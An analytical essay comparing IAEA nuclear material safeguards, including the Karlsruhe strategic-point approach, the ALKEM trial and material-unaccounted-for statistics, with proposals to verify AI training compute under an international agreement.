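# Flow accounting at chokepoints as a model for verifying AI compute use

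## The question and the background it needs

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way to check that its parties comply. One way is to let inspectors into the offices of AI developers, where they could read code, test models and question staff. Another is to measure how much computing the developers do and compare the total with what they have declared, leaving their offices mostly alone. Nuclear inspectors have relied mainly on measurement since the early 1970s. They weigh and count uranium and plutonium at agreed places in a plant and compare the results with the operator's records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs this system, known as safeguards. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), it is the most frequently cited model for international AI governance.

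Open access that gives inspectors confidence can also help spies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The talks did not produce a comprehensive ban, and the narrower treaty agreed that year did not cover underground tests.

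AI developers have many secrets to protect. A trained model, for example, is a file, and anyone who copies it has the product of the whole effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, therefore covers only methods that could keep models, data and code safe from theft.

A developer can choose both kinds of checking. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes figures on how it divides its computing. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its own risk teams have. But a state that must admit inspectors from a rival is in a much harder position than a company that invites evaluators voluntarily, so how far measurement can replace access is a serious question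 for the state.

### The treaty and the fear of espionage

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. States that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states and may keep their weapons, though Article VI commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members renounce nuclear weapons but keep the right to civil nuclear energy. Article III requires these members, but not the nuclear-weapon states, to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

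This was a large new job for the IAEA. *Negotiating Verification* (Roehrlich, 2018) recounts that states had set the agency up mainly to spread civil nuclear technology, and that its inspectors made their first inspection only in 1962, at a Norwegian research reactor. Between June 1970 and March 1971, a committee open to all IAEA members worked out what the new safeguards would involve. It produced a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The agreement's stated objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. Roehrlich writes that the delegates understood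 that inspectors could only detect diversion, not physically stop a state from doing it.

West Germany had a nuclear industry but no nuclear weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty would subject its plants to inspection but not those of its American and British competitors. In March 1967 Thomas Hughes, the head of intelligence at the US State Department, reported to the Secretary of State that West German members of parliament and scientists feared industrial espionage by IAEA inspectors from Communist countries (Hughes, 1967, *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*). One defence expert in the governing Christian Democratic party also worried that Moscow could hinder West German research by alleging that civilian projects secretly served a weapons programme. Western officials replied that a state could veto any particular inspector and that the procedures ruled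 out spying. The United States also suggested that Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, could carry out the inspections for a transition period.

Hughes thought the deepest West German objections to the treaty were political and military, rather than the fear of espionage. West Germans did not want a permanently lower rank than Britain and France, and some hoped for a European nuclear force that the treaty might rule out. So an inspection method that protects secrets may remove one objection without addressing stronger ones.

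Still, the commercial worry was at least partly real. In an Australian diplomatic report, the *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, a German official named Ramisch contradicts an ambassador who had said the issue was dead. Ramisch said that industry still saw espionage as a major concern in making and processing fuel, where small adjustments to fuel parameters had long-term economic value, and that some American fuel companies shared the concern. An engineer walking through a plant might pick up such details, which a scale at the entrance would not record.

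The settlement did much to meet this concern. In the preamble of the NPT, the parties support the principle of safeguarding the flow of fissile material "by use of instruments and other techniques at certain strategic points", an approach that engineers at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre were developing at the time. The IAEA model agreement turned this principle into a limit on routine inspections, in which inspectors may go only to the agreed strategic points and see only the agreed records. The agency may ask only for the information it needs, and a state can keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises for inspectors to examine there. West Germany signed the treaty on 28 November 1969 and ratified it in 1975, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*.

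### What compute is

In AI, the quantity to measure would be compute, the computing work that AI chips do. These chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are specialised processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which are large buildings with high-capacity power lines, cooling equipment and fast cables between the chips. By the figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site that draws 10 megawatts holds roughly 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. The paper puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million.

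The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates or changes a model by processing huge amounts of data and gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer's question. The same chips can usually do either.

Two units matter. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and people usually give the size of a training run in FLOP. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed.) A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, whatever it computes. To get from one to the other, one needs to know how fast the chip is and how hard it worked:

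total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of running × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved

A statement by Anthropic gives some indication of how big a frontier run is. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic had said most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many considerably less. Another user replied that the statement covered only most of the company's 2026 models, so the largest may have used more.

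An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and developers get perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. That is around 8,000 years on one chip, more than nine months on 10,000 chips, or a little over three months on 30,000. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to keep them close together or link them with very fast connections. This is why Baker and colleagues define large-scale compute use as thousands of AI chips working for multiple months.

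*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every chip-hour they use and convert the total into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more per hour. The companies would then publish how the total divides between purposes such as research and serving customers, and an auditor would check the result. The general method, compute accounting, compares the compute a site could have used with the compute its declared work accounts for.

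### Chokepoints and strategic points

A chokepoint is a stage that a needed good must pass through and that few places or firms control. The supply of AI chips has several, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step used for frontier AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory.

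In the IAEA model agreement, a strategic point is a location that the agency selects while studying a plant's design. Together, these points must yield the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. Inspectors measure material at some points, while others have seals and cameras that show whether anything moved between measurements.

A chokepoint depends on the structure of supply and exists whether or not anyone measures anything there, whereas a strategic point exists because the parties agreed on it. The same place can be both, as TSMC's packaging lines would be if inspectors counted finished chips there. But a power meter at the entrance to a data centre could be a strategic point even if there were thousands of data centres with different owners and none was a chokepoint. A chokepoint disappears when new suppliers appear, while a strategic point loses its value when the measurements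 taken there no longer account for what happens in the rest of the plant.

### The case for transfer

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared nuclear and AI verification in detail, after finding no earlier study that had examined the comparison closely. He concluded that substantial preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI training to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which they have not yet done. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centres and relying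 on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools are not ready.

These judgements cover many methods at once. The narrower claim, that accounting for compute could achieve most of what safeguards achieve for nuclear material, rests on six premises. In Daley's example of an agreement, the United States and China may carry out a training run above a set amount of compute only if it is declared in advance and monitored.

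1. Compute is a necessary input to the restricted activity. Nobody can train a model above the agreed size without a great deal of it, just as nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material.

2. Compute can be counted. There is a unit, and there are instruments or records from which the operator and the inspecting body would arrive at the same figure. For plutonium the unit is the gram.

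3. Compute passes through few places. A small number of factories make the chips, and the chips that matter work in a manageable number of large data centres, so that a limited set of strategic points can cover them.

4. Measurement error is small beside the quantity that matters. No account balances exactly. A site with 500,000 H100s has about 4.4 billion chip-hours in a year, and the run of 70 million chip-hours worked out above would be 1.6 per cent of that. If the inspecting body could not measure the site's use more closely than this, a forbidden run might pass for error.

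5. Undeclared stocks would be found. The first four premises help to show that declarations are correct. This one concerns completeness, that is, whether the parties declared everything they have.

6. Counting reveals less than open access and still suffices for the rules agreed. Both halves have to hold for the same set of measurements. A method that protects every secret is no use if it cannot detect a breach, and one that detects every breach by exposing the code has lost its advantage over open inspection.

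If all six hold, the parties can verify the agreement by counting compute at agreed points, without open-ended access to developers' facilities and code.

The method depends on some premises more than others. If developers could carry out the restricted activity with very little compute, even perfect records would not show whether they had done so. Counting chips would be slower and more expensive if many factories made them, but it might still work.

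The sixth premise also depends on what the parties decide to restrict. Daley's rule concerns the size of a training run, which is an amount of compute, but other rules concern the model. One example in Baker is a rule that training should stop once a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level on an objective test. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own figures and a list of the measure's drawbacks. An inspecting body could not determine the test result or the loss from a count of chip-hours. It would need some access to the model or to trustworthy records of its training.

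## The strategic point in nuclear safeguards

The rule that confines routine inspections to strategic points began as an engineering argument at the Karlsruhe research centre. Gmelin, Gupta and Häfele set it out in *On Modern Safeguard in the Field of Peaceful Application of Nuclear Energy* in May 1968, two months before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. In *Bonn und die Bombe*, a critical history of West German nuclear weapons policy, Küntzel calls their approach the Karlsruhe doctrine and credits the term "strategic point" to Häfele. The idea was older than the paper, since the Foreign Office in Bonn was already asking in 1967 for automatic checks at important points of the fuel cycle.

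### Why inspectors should follow the material

Gmelin, Gupta and Häfele thought weapons factories were virtually impossible to detect, so inspectors could not simply look for them and leave the civil industry alone. But a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and if all the material in the civil industry stays there, none of it can end up in a weapon. They called checking that it stays there an indirect approach. Inspectors track the material, and civil reactors and factories matter only because material passes through them.

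The argument covers only material that starts out in the civil industry. A state could make plutonium in a secret reactor without creating any discrepancy in its civil accounts, a possibility that later led the IAEA to seek wider access.

The first of their three measures was containment. A reactor building is almost a sealed box. If fuel can enter and leave only through one controlled door, inspectors do not need to know how much plutonium is inside. They can check once, early in construction, that the building has no other way out for fuel. Seals serve the same purpose for material in transit. Gmelin and colleagues wrote that if containment were perfect everywhere, no other measure would be necessary.

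Reactors suit this method because their fuel comes in bundles of sealed rods, which are easy to count and hard to carry past a guard. Two other kinds of plant handle the material loose. A fabrication plant turns uranium or plutonium powder into fuel, and a reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel in acid to recover the plutonium. Someone could take out powder or liquid in small amounts, and gate controls may miss some of them. So the second method was to measure the flow of material at strategic points, starting with the entrances and exits of each plant.

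Measuring what enters and leaves a plant depends on containment. The walls ensure that whatever enters either leaves through a known exit or is still inside, so nobody has to follow it from machine to machine. Without them, material could leave by another route and not be measured.

Small errors in the flow measurements add up over time, so someone occasionally has to establish how much material the plant contains. This inventory taking was the third measure, and it was meant to be rare. A reprocessing plant rinses out its equipment about twice a year anyway, which turns the plant's contents into a flow that inspectors can measure at the exit point without going in. An operator could instead count the material in place, provided the result was accurate enough.

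### What sits between two points

Every working plant has some material in its pipes, tanks and machines, which engineers call the hold-up. This is the main difficulty in the scheme. If less plutonium comes out of a plant in a month than went in, the missing plutonium may have been stolen, or the hold-up may have grown. Measurements taken only where material enters and leaves the plant cannot distinguish between the two. If the operator keeps the hold-up constant, however, input and output should match, and a shortfall is a reason for suspicion.

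A large hold-up is also a problem because material that stays in place never passes a measuring point, so only the walls protect it. Gmelin and colleagues therefore wanted the ratio of hold-up to throughput to be as small as possible. A designer can reduce it by adding a strategic point in the middle of the plant, which leaves less material between each pair of points, but each extra point also brings inspectors further into the plant. Gmelin and colleagues advised starting with entrances and exits alone and adding points only until the system reached the required accuracy.

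In *Safeguards System Studies and Fuel Cycle Analysis*, a paper for a Washington conference that November, Häfele, Gmelin and colleagues (1968) acknowledged that if the plant was rinsed for inventory only once or twice a year, six to twelve months could pass before anyone detected a diversion. They looked for ways to work out the hold-up while the plant was running. A mathematical model of each production step fitted the data fairly well, but they judged it ineffective for safeguards, because an operator could vary the hold-up at will and because inspectors would need an intimate knowledge of the plant, which the whole scheme was meant to make unnecessary. They had more hope for tracers. If the operator adds a small amount of a marked isotope at the entrance, the time it takes to reach the exit, multiplied by the flow rate, gives the amount of material in between. This method still needed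 a lot of development.

The best illustration of a well-chosen point is the dissolver, the tank at the start of a reprocessing plant where acid dissolves the used fuel. A reactor creates plutonium inside its fuel as it runs, and inspectors need to know how much. To calculate the amount from the reactor's power output with an accuracy of 1 to 2 per cent, they would also need to know how the power was distributed inside the reactor, how the operator loaded the fuel and moved the control rods, and the energy spectrum of the neutrons. They would even need to know operators' plans to get more power out of existing reactors, and those plans had high commercial value. Gmelin and colleagues called this approach a "dead end road" because it would require almost every detail of the reactor's design and operation and would probably still give an unsatisfactory answer.

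Instead, inspectors can count the fuel bundles, make sure that each one reaches the dissolver, and measure the plutonium there once it is in solution. They then don't need the reactor's operating records. This works only if the fuel goes to a reprocessing plant, as Häfele and colleagues assumed it would for most reactors of the time. Measuring plutonium in used fuel without dissolving it would have taken far more effort.

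For AI, the closest equivalent to the reactor's operating records would be a developer's code and training logs. To do without such records, inspectors need a later stage, like the dissolver, that all the material has to pass through and where they can measure the quantity directly.

Keeping inspectors out of the process area also takes a lot of equipment at its edges. In *Development of Safeguards Procedures for a Reprocessing Plant Similar to the WAK*, written under a contract with the IAEA, Hagen, Nentwich and colleagues (1970) planned safeguards for the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant, which could process about 40 tonnes of uranium oxide a year. Inspectors would work in the fuel store, the product and waste stores, and an inspection room, not yet built, outside the process area. They could also collect samples in the plant's laboratory. They could ignore the chemical steps that separate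 and purify the plutonium. But around the dissolver and the tank where the solution is measured, the plan called for load sensors on the crane, radiation monitors, television cameras and liquid detectors on the connecting pipes. Hagen and colleagues put the cost of the safeguards at about 3 per cent of the cost of reprocessing, much of it for chemical analysis.

### The commercial case

Gmelin and colleagues also thought it undesirable for inspectors to "go everywhere at any time", and supported this with figures on the cost of electricity. They expected a coal plant of the late 1970s to produce power at 6.2 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a US cent), of which 4.1 mills would be fuel. An ordinary nuclear plant would cost more to build, but its fuel would cost only 1.75 mills, bringing the total to 4.3. Nuclear power was therefore competitive because its fuel cycle was cheap,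 and inspectors most wanted to enter the plants that made it cheap.

They then asked what an increase of 0.1 mill per kilowatt-hour would mean for a fast breeder, a reactor that runs on plutonium and produces more of it. A 1,000-megawatt plant running at 80 per cent of capacity for 30 years would incur an extra $21 million, or $8.6 million when discounted to the start of the plant's life. The plant would cost around $100 million to build. Competing bids could usually differ by no more than about 5 per cent, or $5 million, so an increase of 0.1 mill could decide who got the order.

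The calculation shows how thin the margins were, but not that inspectors would eliminate them. By the same paper's figures, fuel fabrication costs would have to rise from $100 to $130 per kilogram to add 0.1 mill. There is no estimate of how much inspectors inside a plant would add, but they would have had to be very disruptive to raise fabrication costs by 30 per cent.

The argument from secrecy is stronger, because a single visit can reveal a secret. Gmelin, Gupta and Häfele ranked types of plant by this risk. A visitor would learn little from a reactor. The general method of reprocessing was widely known, but details such as how the operator changed the chemical state of the plutonium had commercial value. Fabrication was more sensitive, as the German official Ramisch also said, and isotope separation, which enriches uranium, was the most sensitive. Yet inspectors had to cover separation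 plants like any others. Confining inspectors to strategic points seemed the best way to combine effective safeguards with secrecy.

Another complaint was that no existing system had set a numerical standard for when an inspection was finished, so in principle an inspector could always ask for one more measurement or one more room. Gmelin and colleagues called these systems "open ended" and described this as "the ultimate point of concern". They proposed that safeguards should be considered adequate if the material balance closes within y per cent, with x per cent confidence, and suggested 95 for x and 2 for y as an illustration. With such a rule, a designer can work out how many strategic points a plant needs and how accurate the instruments must be, and the operator knows what will satisfy the inspectors.

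The choice of numbers is still partly political. They acknowledged this, saying that safeguards should make diversion less likely but could not make it impossible. One weakness of a percentage standard is that two per cent of a larger plant's throughput is more plutonium, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. When the Karlsruhe group set targets for its own instruments later that year, it started from an absolute quantity.

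### The trial at ALKEM

Between May and September 1968 the group tested the scheme at ALKEM, a company on the Karlsruhe site that processed about 200 kilograms of plutonium a year under commercial conditions. The IAEA, Euratom, the US Atomic Energy Commission and the West German research ministry sent observers. The inspectors followed one production run, in which ALKEM made 186 fuel pins (thin metal tubes filled with pellets) from about 200 kilograms of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide. To make the test realistic, the company's managers secretly removed some plutonium during the run. The inspectors had to work out how much was missing using only the material balance.

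There were four strategic points:

- at the plutonium store and a nearby glove box, the inspectors weighed and sampled the incoming material and the scrap;
- at the last check on the pellets, they measured gamma radiation from a random sample of 30 pellets in each batch of about 600;
- at a calorimeter, they measured the heat that the plutonium in the finished pins gives off as it decays;
- in the waste room, a neutron counter estimated how much plutonium the company was throwing away.

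Häfele and colleagues wanted future instruments to measure plutonium in finished pins to within 0.4 per cent, and uranium-235 to within 1.6 per cent. At the throughput they expected in German plants in the early 1970s, these errors would add up to about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. At ALKEM, measurements of the incoming plutonium were accurate to 0.4 per cent and those of the pellets to 0.5 per cent per batch. The prototype calorimeter was less accurate, with errors of 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. The neutron counter was off by about 8 per cent, but this mattered little because the waste contained only 128 grams of plutonium.

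According to the balance, about 5,070 grams of plutonium went in and about 5,022 came out. The difference was 48 grams, with a standard deviation of 8 grams. The managers had taken 42 grams. Without knowing that figure, the inspectors could say with 95 per cent probability that at least 35 grams were missing.

This result was impressive but partly lucky, because the measurement errors happened to raise the apparent loss by 6 grams. Had they lowered it by 6 grams, the same calculation would have supported a claim of only about 22 grams. Häfele and colleagues calculated that if an operator took 42 grams, the inspectors had a 22 per cent chance of being able to claim 35 grams or more at that level of probability, and a 98.9 per cent chance of being able to claim at least 10. The inspectors were therefore very likely to detect a loss, but less likely to establish nearly all of it.

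The trial's result also depends on the plutonium supplied being 5,070 grams, the figure in the paper's balance. The paper's description of the run gives 4,909 grams, and the difference is almost four times the amount the managers took. Another limit is that the run was small. A standard deviation of 8 grams is 0.16 per cent of the input, and the same percentage of a tonne of plutonium would be 1.6 kilograms. Gupta, Gmelin and colleagues (1969) noted in *Safeguards Measures and Efforts in Conceptual Fabrication Plants for Uranium and Plutonium* that, for a given accuracy of measurement, uncertainty generally grows with throughput.

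The trial did less well at keeping inspectors out, because ALKEM had not designed its plant for this purpose. The plutonium store had no scales, so inspectors had to accompany the plutonium through the plant to the glove box where they could weigh it. They also had to enter the pellet production area. The exercise needed three safeguards staff at all times and took about 900 working hours, more than half of them for the gamma measurements. None of the main instruments was tamper-proof. Gmelin, Nentwich and Otto (1969), in *Safeguard Exercise at the Fabrication Plant ALKEM*, called the extra steps "special measures" and expected that better-designed plants would not need them.

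Gupta and colleagues designed such plants. In their design for a factory making 230 tonnes of uranium fuel a year, everything containing uranium arrives and leaves through a single storage area, which also has the measuring instruments. The factory has one strategic point and needs one inspector. They argued that good safeguards and good management go together, since operators also want accurate accounts, small losses and little effort spent on measurement. This is true of an honest operator, but it is less reassuring about one who intends to divert material, because that operator also wants accurate accounts but has no reason to share them.

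The Karlsruhe group could hope to influence how new plants were built because most of the world's reprocessing and fabrication plants did not exist yet. Many of the data centres that an AI agreement would cover are already running, so inspectors there would start in a position more like the one at ALKEM.

### From Karlsruhe to the model agreement

The preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed the Karlsruhe principle but did not specify where inspectors could go, so the IAEA committee that drafted the model agreement had to decide. The agency's statute gave inspectors "access at all times to all places and data". The American delegation came to Vienna hoping to keep the agency's existing rules, and the Soviet delegation at first strongly opposed the Karlsruhe approach.

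Küntzel shows that West Germany had a good deal of leverage. When it signed the treaty, it declared that safeguards must apply only to nuclear material and follow the principle of strategic points, and it made ratification depend on this. Japan was waiting for West Germany before it ratified. The Soviet Union wanted West Germany in the treaty and softened its opposition after talks with the German delegation.

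The two sides also disagreed about how often to inspect. The United States and Britain favoured inspections frequent enough to catch a diversion before a state could build a bomb. In 1970 the IAEA estimated that making a bomb from separated plutonium would take ten days, which would have required a full inventory of a reprocessing plant every ten days. The agency's staff suggested rinsing the plant every three months as a compromise with the operators' interests, but the committee had dropped the approach early on.

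The IAEA model agreement that came out of these talks kept the main elements of the Karlsruhe scheme but changed their order. Gmelin, Gupta and Häfele had put containment first. The agreement makes material accountancy the measure of "fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance as important complements. It also requires the agency to state how much material is unaccounted for in each part of a plant that has its own balance, and how accurate that figure is. This is close to the numerical standard Karlsruhe had asked for, but the agreement does not set values for x and y.

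Under the agreement's definition, the strategic points together provide the information that safeguards need "under normal conditions". That phrase allows for other rules when something looks wrong.

Several provisions protect commercial secrets. The agency must take every precaution to protect what it learns, and may share details only with its governing board and with staff who need them for their work. A state may also ask for a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that step, but routine access gives them no right to watch what happens in between. This option is limited technically because the agency must also relate the size of each area to how accurately it can draw up a balance there. If the step loses material in ways that are hard to measure, giving it a separate area does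 not make the balance more accurate.

The access rules distinguish three kinds of inspection, including ad hoc and routine inspections. Before the two sides have agreed on the strategic points, inspectors can make ad hoc inspections to check the state's first declaration, and may go anywhere that the declaration or their own visits indicate there is nuclear material. Once the points are agreed, inspectors switch to routine inspections, which give them narrower access. The agreement also caps inspections of a reactor at 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the cap rises with the amount of material and is never below 450 inspector-days. Such a plant normally gets at least 24 hours' notice, and most others a week, though some routine inspections can be unannounced.

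If the agency finds that what it has learned from the state and from routine inspections is not adequate, it can use a special inspection to seek more information and access to other locations. It must first consult the state and obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State". A dispute can go to the agency's board or to arbitration, and if the matter is urgent, the board can call on the state to act without delay. The agency can therefore ask for more than the strict limits on routine access allow, but a state with something to hide can slow the process.

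### What Bonn wanted and did not get

Küntzel writes that the West German government's ideal inspector resembled a gas-meter reader, who records how much fuel a household uses without going inside. A 1967 Foreign Office paper described "black boxes" on the chimney. Gmelin, Gupta and Häfele expected tamper-proof instruments to take four or five years to develop, and wanted them to gradually replace inspectors as far as possible. In 1992 Küntzel reported that, despite large research programmes at Karlsruhe, the instruments still could not replace inspectors in this way. Plants that handled plutonium and uranium in loose form still needed human inspectors.

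Bonn did not get an absolute limit on access either. One article of the model agreement confines routine inspections to strategic points, but the agreement defines these to include any place the IAEA needs to do its job. Küntzel describes this as a compromise that postponed the argument over what the term meant. Bonn had also wanted Euratom to inspect sites in the European Community, with the IAEA only reviewing its methods, but had to accept a shared arrangement after long negotiations.

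Even so, Küntzel judges that the West German delegation achieved everything in its instructions from Bonn. He does not regard this as a success for safeguards, because he thinks the negotiators put making the treaty acceptable ahead of making its checks credible. He also finds it perverse that fast breeders, which made plutonium a commercial fuel and so raised the risk of proliferation, became a reason to make inspections less intrusive. Myron Kratzer, who led the American delegation, remembered the talks differently. He told Küntzel that the Americans had been trying to satisfy themselves, and had accepted the result because it satisfied them.

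West Germany fell furthest short of its aims on equal treatment. It wanted the United States and Britain to put all their civil nuclear plants under the same safeguards, partly for fairness and partly because countries that had to admit inspectors themselves would want to keep inspections light. In December 1967 both governments offered to accept safeguards, but in 1985 the IAEA was inspecting only four of about 250 civil nuclear plants in the United States.

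## The material balance and its errors

Inspectors who stay at the strategic points have to work out from their measurements whether any material is missing from the rest of the plant. They use ordinary bookkeeping, except that every entry is a measurement with a small error. These errors hardly matter at a small plant, but at the largest plants they can hide enough plutonium for about thirty bombs.

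### The account

The IAEA divides plants into material balance areas. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines each as an area where it is possible to determine how much material every transfer brings in or takes out and, when necessary, how much is inside. A reprocessing plant might have three: the fuel store and dissolver, the chemical process, and the product store. Key measurement points are strategic points where the material is in a measurable form, such as an entrance, exit or store.

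For each area the operator keeps a book inventory, which is the stock at the last count plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. About once a year the operator stops work, cleans out the equipment and measures what is actually there. This is the physical inventory. The difference between the two is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

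Suppose an area starts with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 990 kg. The book inventory is then 310 kg. If the operator finds only 306 kg, MUF is 4 kg. A negative MUF is an apparent gain. Shipments in this formula include waste, so an operator can hide a theft by overstating the plutonium in the waste, unless inspectors check the waste.

An operator who has taken plutonium can try to hide the loss in two ways. One is to record the closing stock truthfully, so that the loss shows up as material unaccounted for (MUF), and hope that it passes for measurement error. The other is to leave the missing plutonium on the books. MUF then looks normal, and inspectors will notice the loss only if they measure the depleted containers themselves and compare the results with the operator's figures. Inspectors therefore remeasure a random sample of containers as well as checking the operator's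 arithmetic.

### Telling a loss from an error

A MUF of 4 kg can arise without any theft, because powder sticks to equipment, clerks make mistakes, and instruments are imperfect. Some instrument errors are random and tend to cancel out over many measurements. Others are systematic. If a scale reads half a per cent high every time, weighing things more often does not reduce the error.

Statisticians combine all these errors into the standard deviation of MUF, written σ, which is the typical size of MUF when nothing is missing. In the 1970s the IAEA drew up values of σ that well-run plants should achieve, expressed as a share of the material in the balance. These are 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing, 4 per cent for separate scrap stores and 25 per cent for separate waste stores.

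The inspecting body then has to choose an alarm level, a value of MUF above which it will investigate. If the level is low, honest operators will often set off the alarm. If it is high, real losses will go unnoticed. The IAEA's advisory group on safeguards recommended a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion and a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

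The size of loss that meets this standard follows from the shape of the bell curve, which measurement errors roughly follow when there are many of them. If nothing is missing, MUF varies around zero and exceeds 1.645σ only 5 per cent of the time, so an alarm at that level has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If a quantity L is missing, MUF varies around L instead, with the same spread. It will then exceed the alarm level 95 per cent of the time if L is a further 1.645σ above that level:

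L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

A loss therefore has to be about 3.3 standard deviations for the inspectors to catch it 95 per cent of the time. They would catch a loss equal to the alarm level, 1.645σ, only half the time. At ALKEM, σ was 8 grams, so the loss needed for 95 per cent detection was about 26 grams, well below the 42 grams that the managers removed.

With the same instruments, fewer false alarms mean more missed losses. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise the alarm threshold to 2.33σ and the reliably detectable loss to almost 4σ. But frequent false alarms interrupt production, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators may ignore the alarms or switch them off. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) thought that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 people would accept more false alarms in return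 for better detection, as they had at airports.

All of this assumes that the inspectors know σ, which in the 1980s they often did not. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that the data on measurement errors were often incomplete or poor, so inspectors rarely had firm grounds for challenging an operator's figures. The IAEA later began to estimate operators' errors itself by comparing its measurements of identical samples with theirs.

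### How much, and how soon

Whether an error is small depends on how much material a bomb needs. The IAEA's estimate of this amount, called the significant quantity, allows for the material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing. The agency has also estimated how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming the state had already built and tested everything else. Lyman gives the detection deadlines that the agency derived from these estimates.

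| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide or solution | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

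The one-month deadlines apply to abrupt diversion, in which a state takes the whole amount at once. For gradual diversion, Kuperman and colleagues give a limit of one year from when the diversion starts. Even the one-month deadline is not very tight, since a state might turn plutonium oxide into metal in less time. It would still have to transport the material and assemble the bomb, however.

The deadlines now vary by state. The IAEA can extend them for a state if it has concluded that the state has no undeclared material. It now writes a separate plan for each state, which can set the probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given time. The significant quantities are the same for every state.

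### The large plant

Because σ is a percentage and the significant quantity is a fixed weight, the same σ amounts to more significant quantities at a larger plant. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan was designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, from which it could recover up to 8 tonnes of plutonium, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project for the plant, calculated in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009) that one per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

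But 80 kg is only one standard deviation. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be 3.29 times as large:

3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg ≈ 33 significant quantities

With an annual balance and the same alarm level, a loss of 8 kg, enough for one bomb, would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time. The alarm would go off 5 per cent of the time even with no loss, so the balance on its own is almost useless for detecting a theft of that size.

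Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published nearly the same result in 1990. According to Lyman, Miller estimated that the smallest loss accounting could be expected to detect at Rokkasho was 246 kg, with 1 per cent error and one inventory a year. Dividing by 3.29 gives a σ of about 75 kg, which is 1 per cent of an annual throughput of around 7,500 kg. The small difference from 263 kg would be explained if Miller assumed that the used fuel contained slightly less than 1 per cent plutonium.

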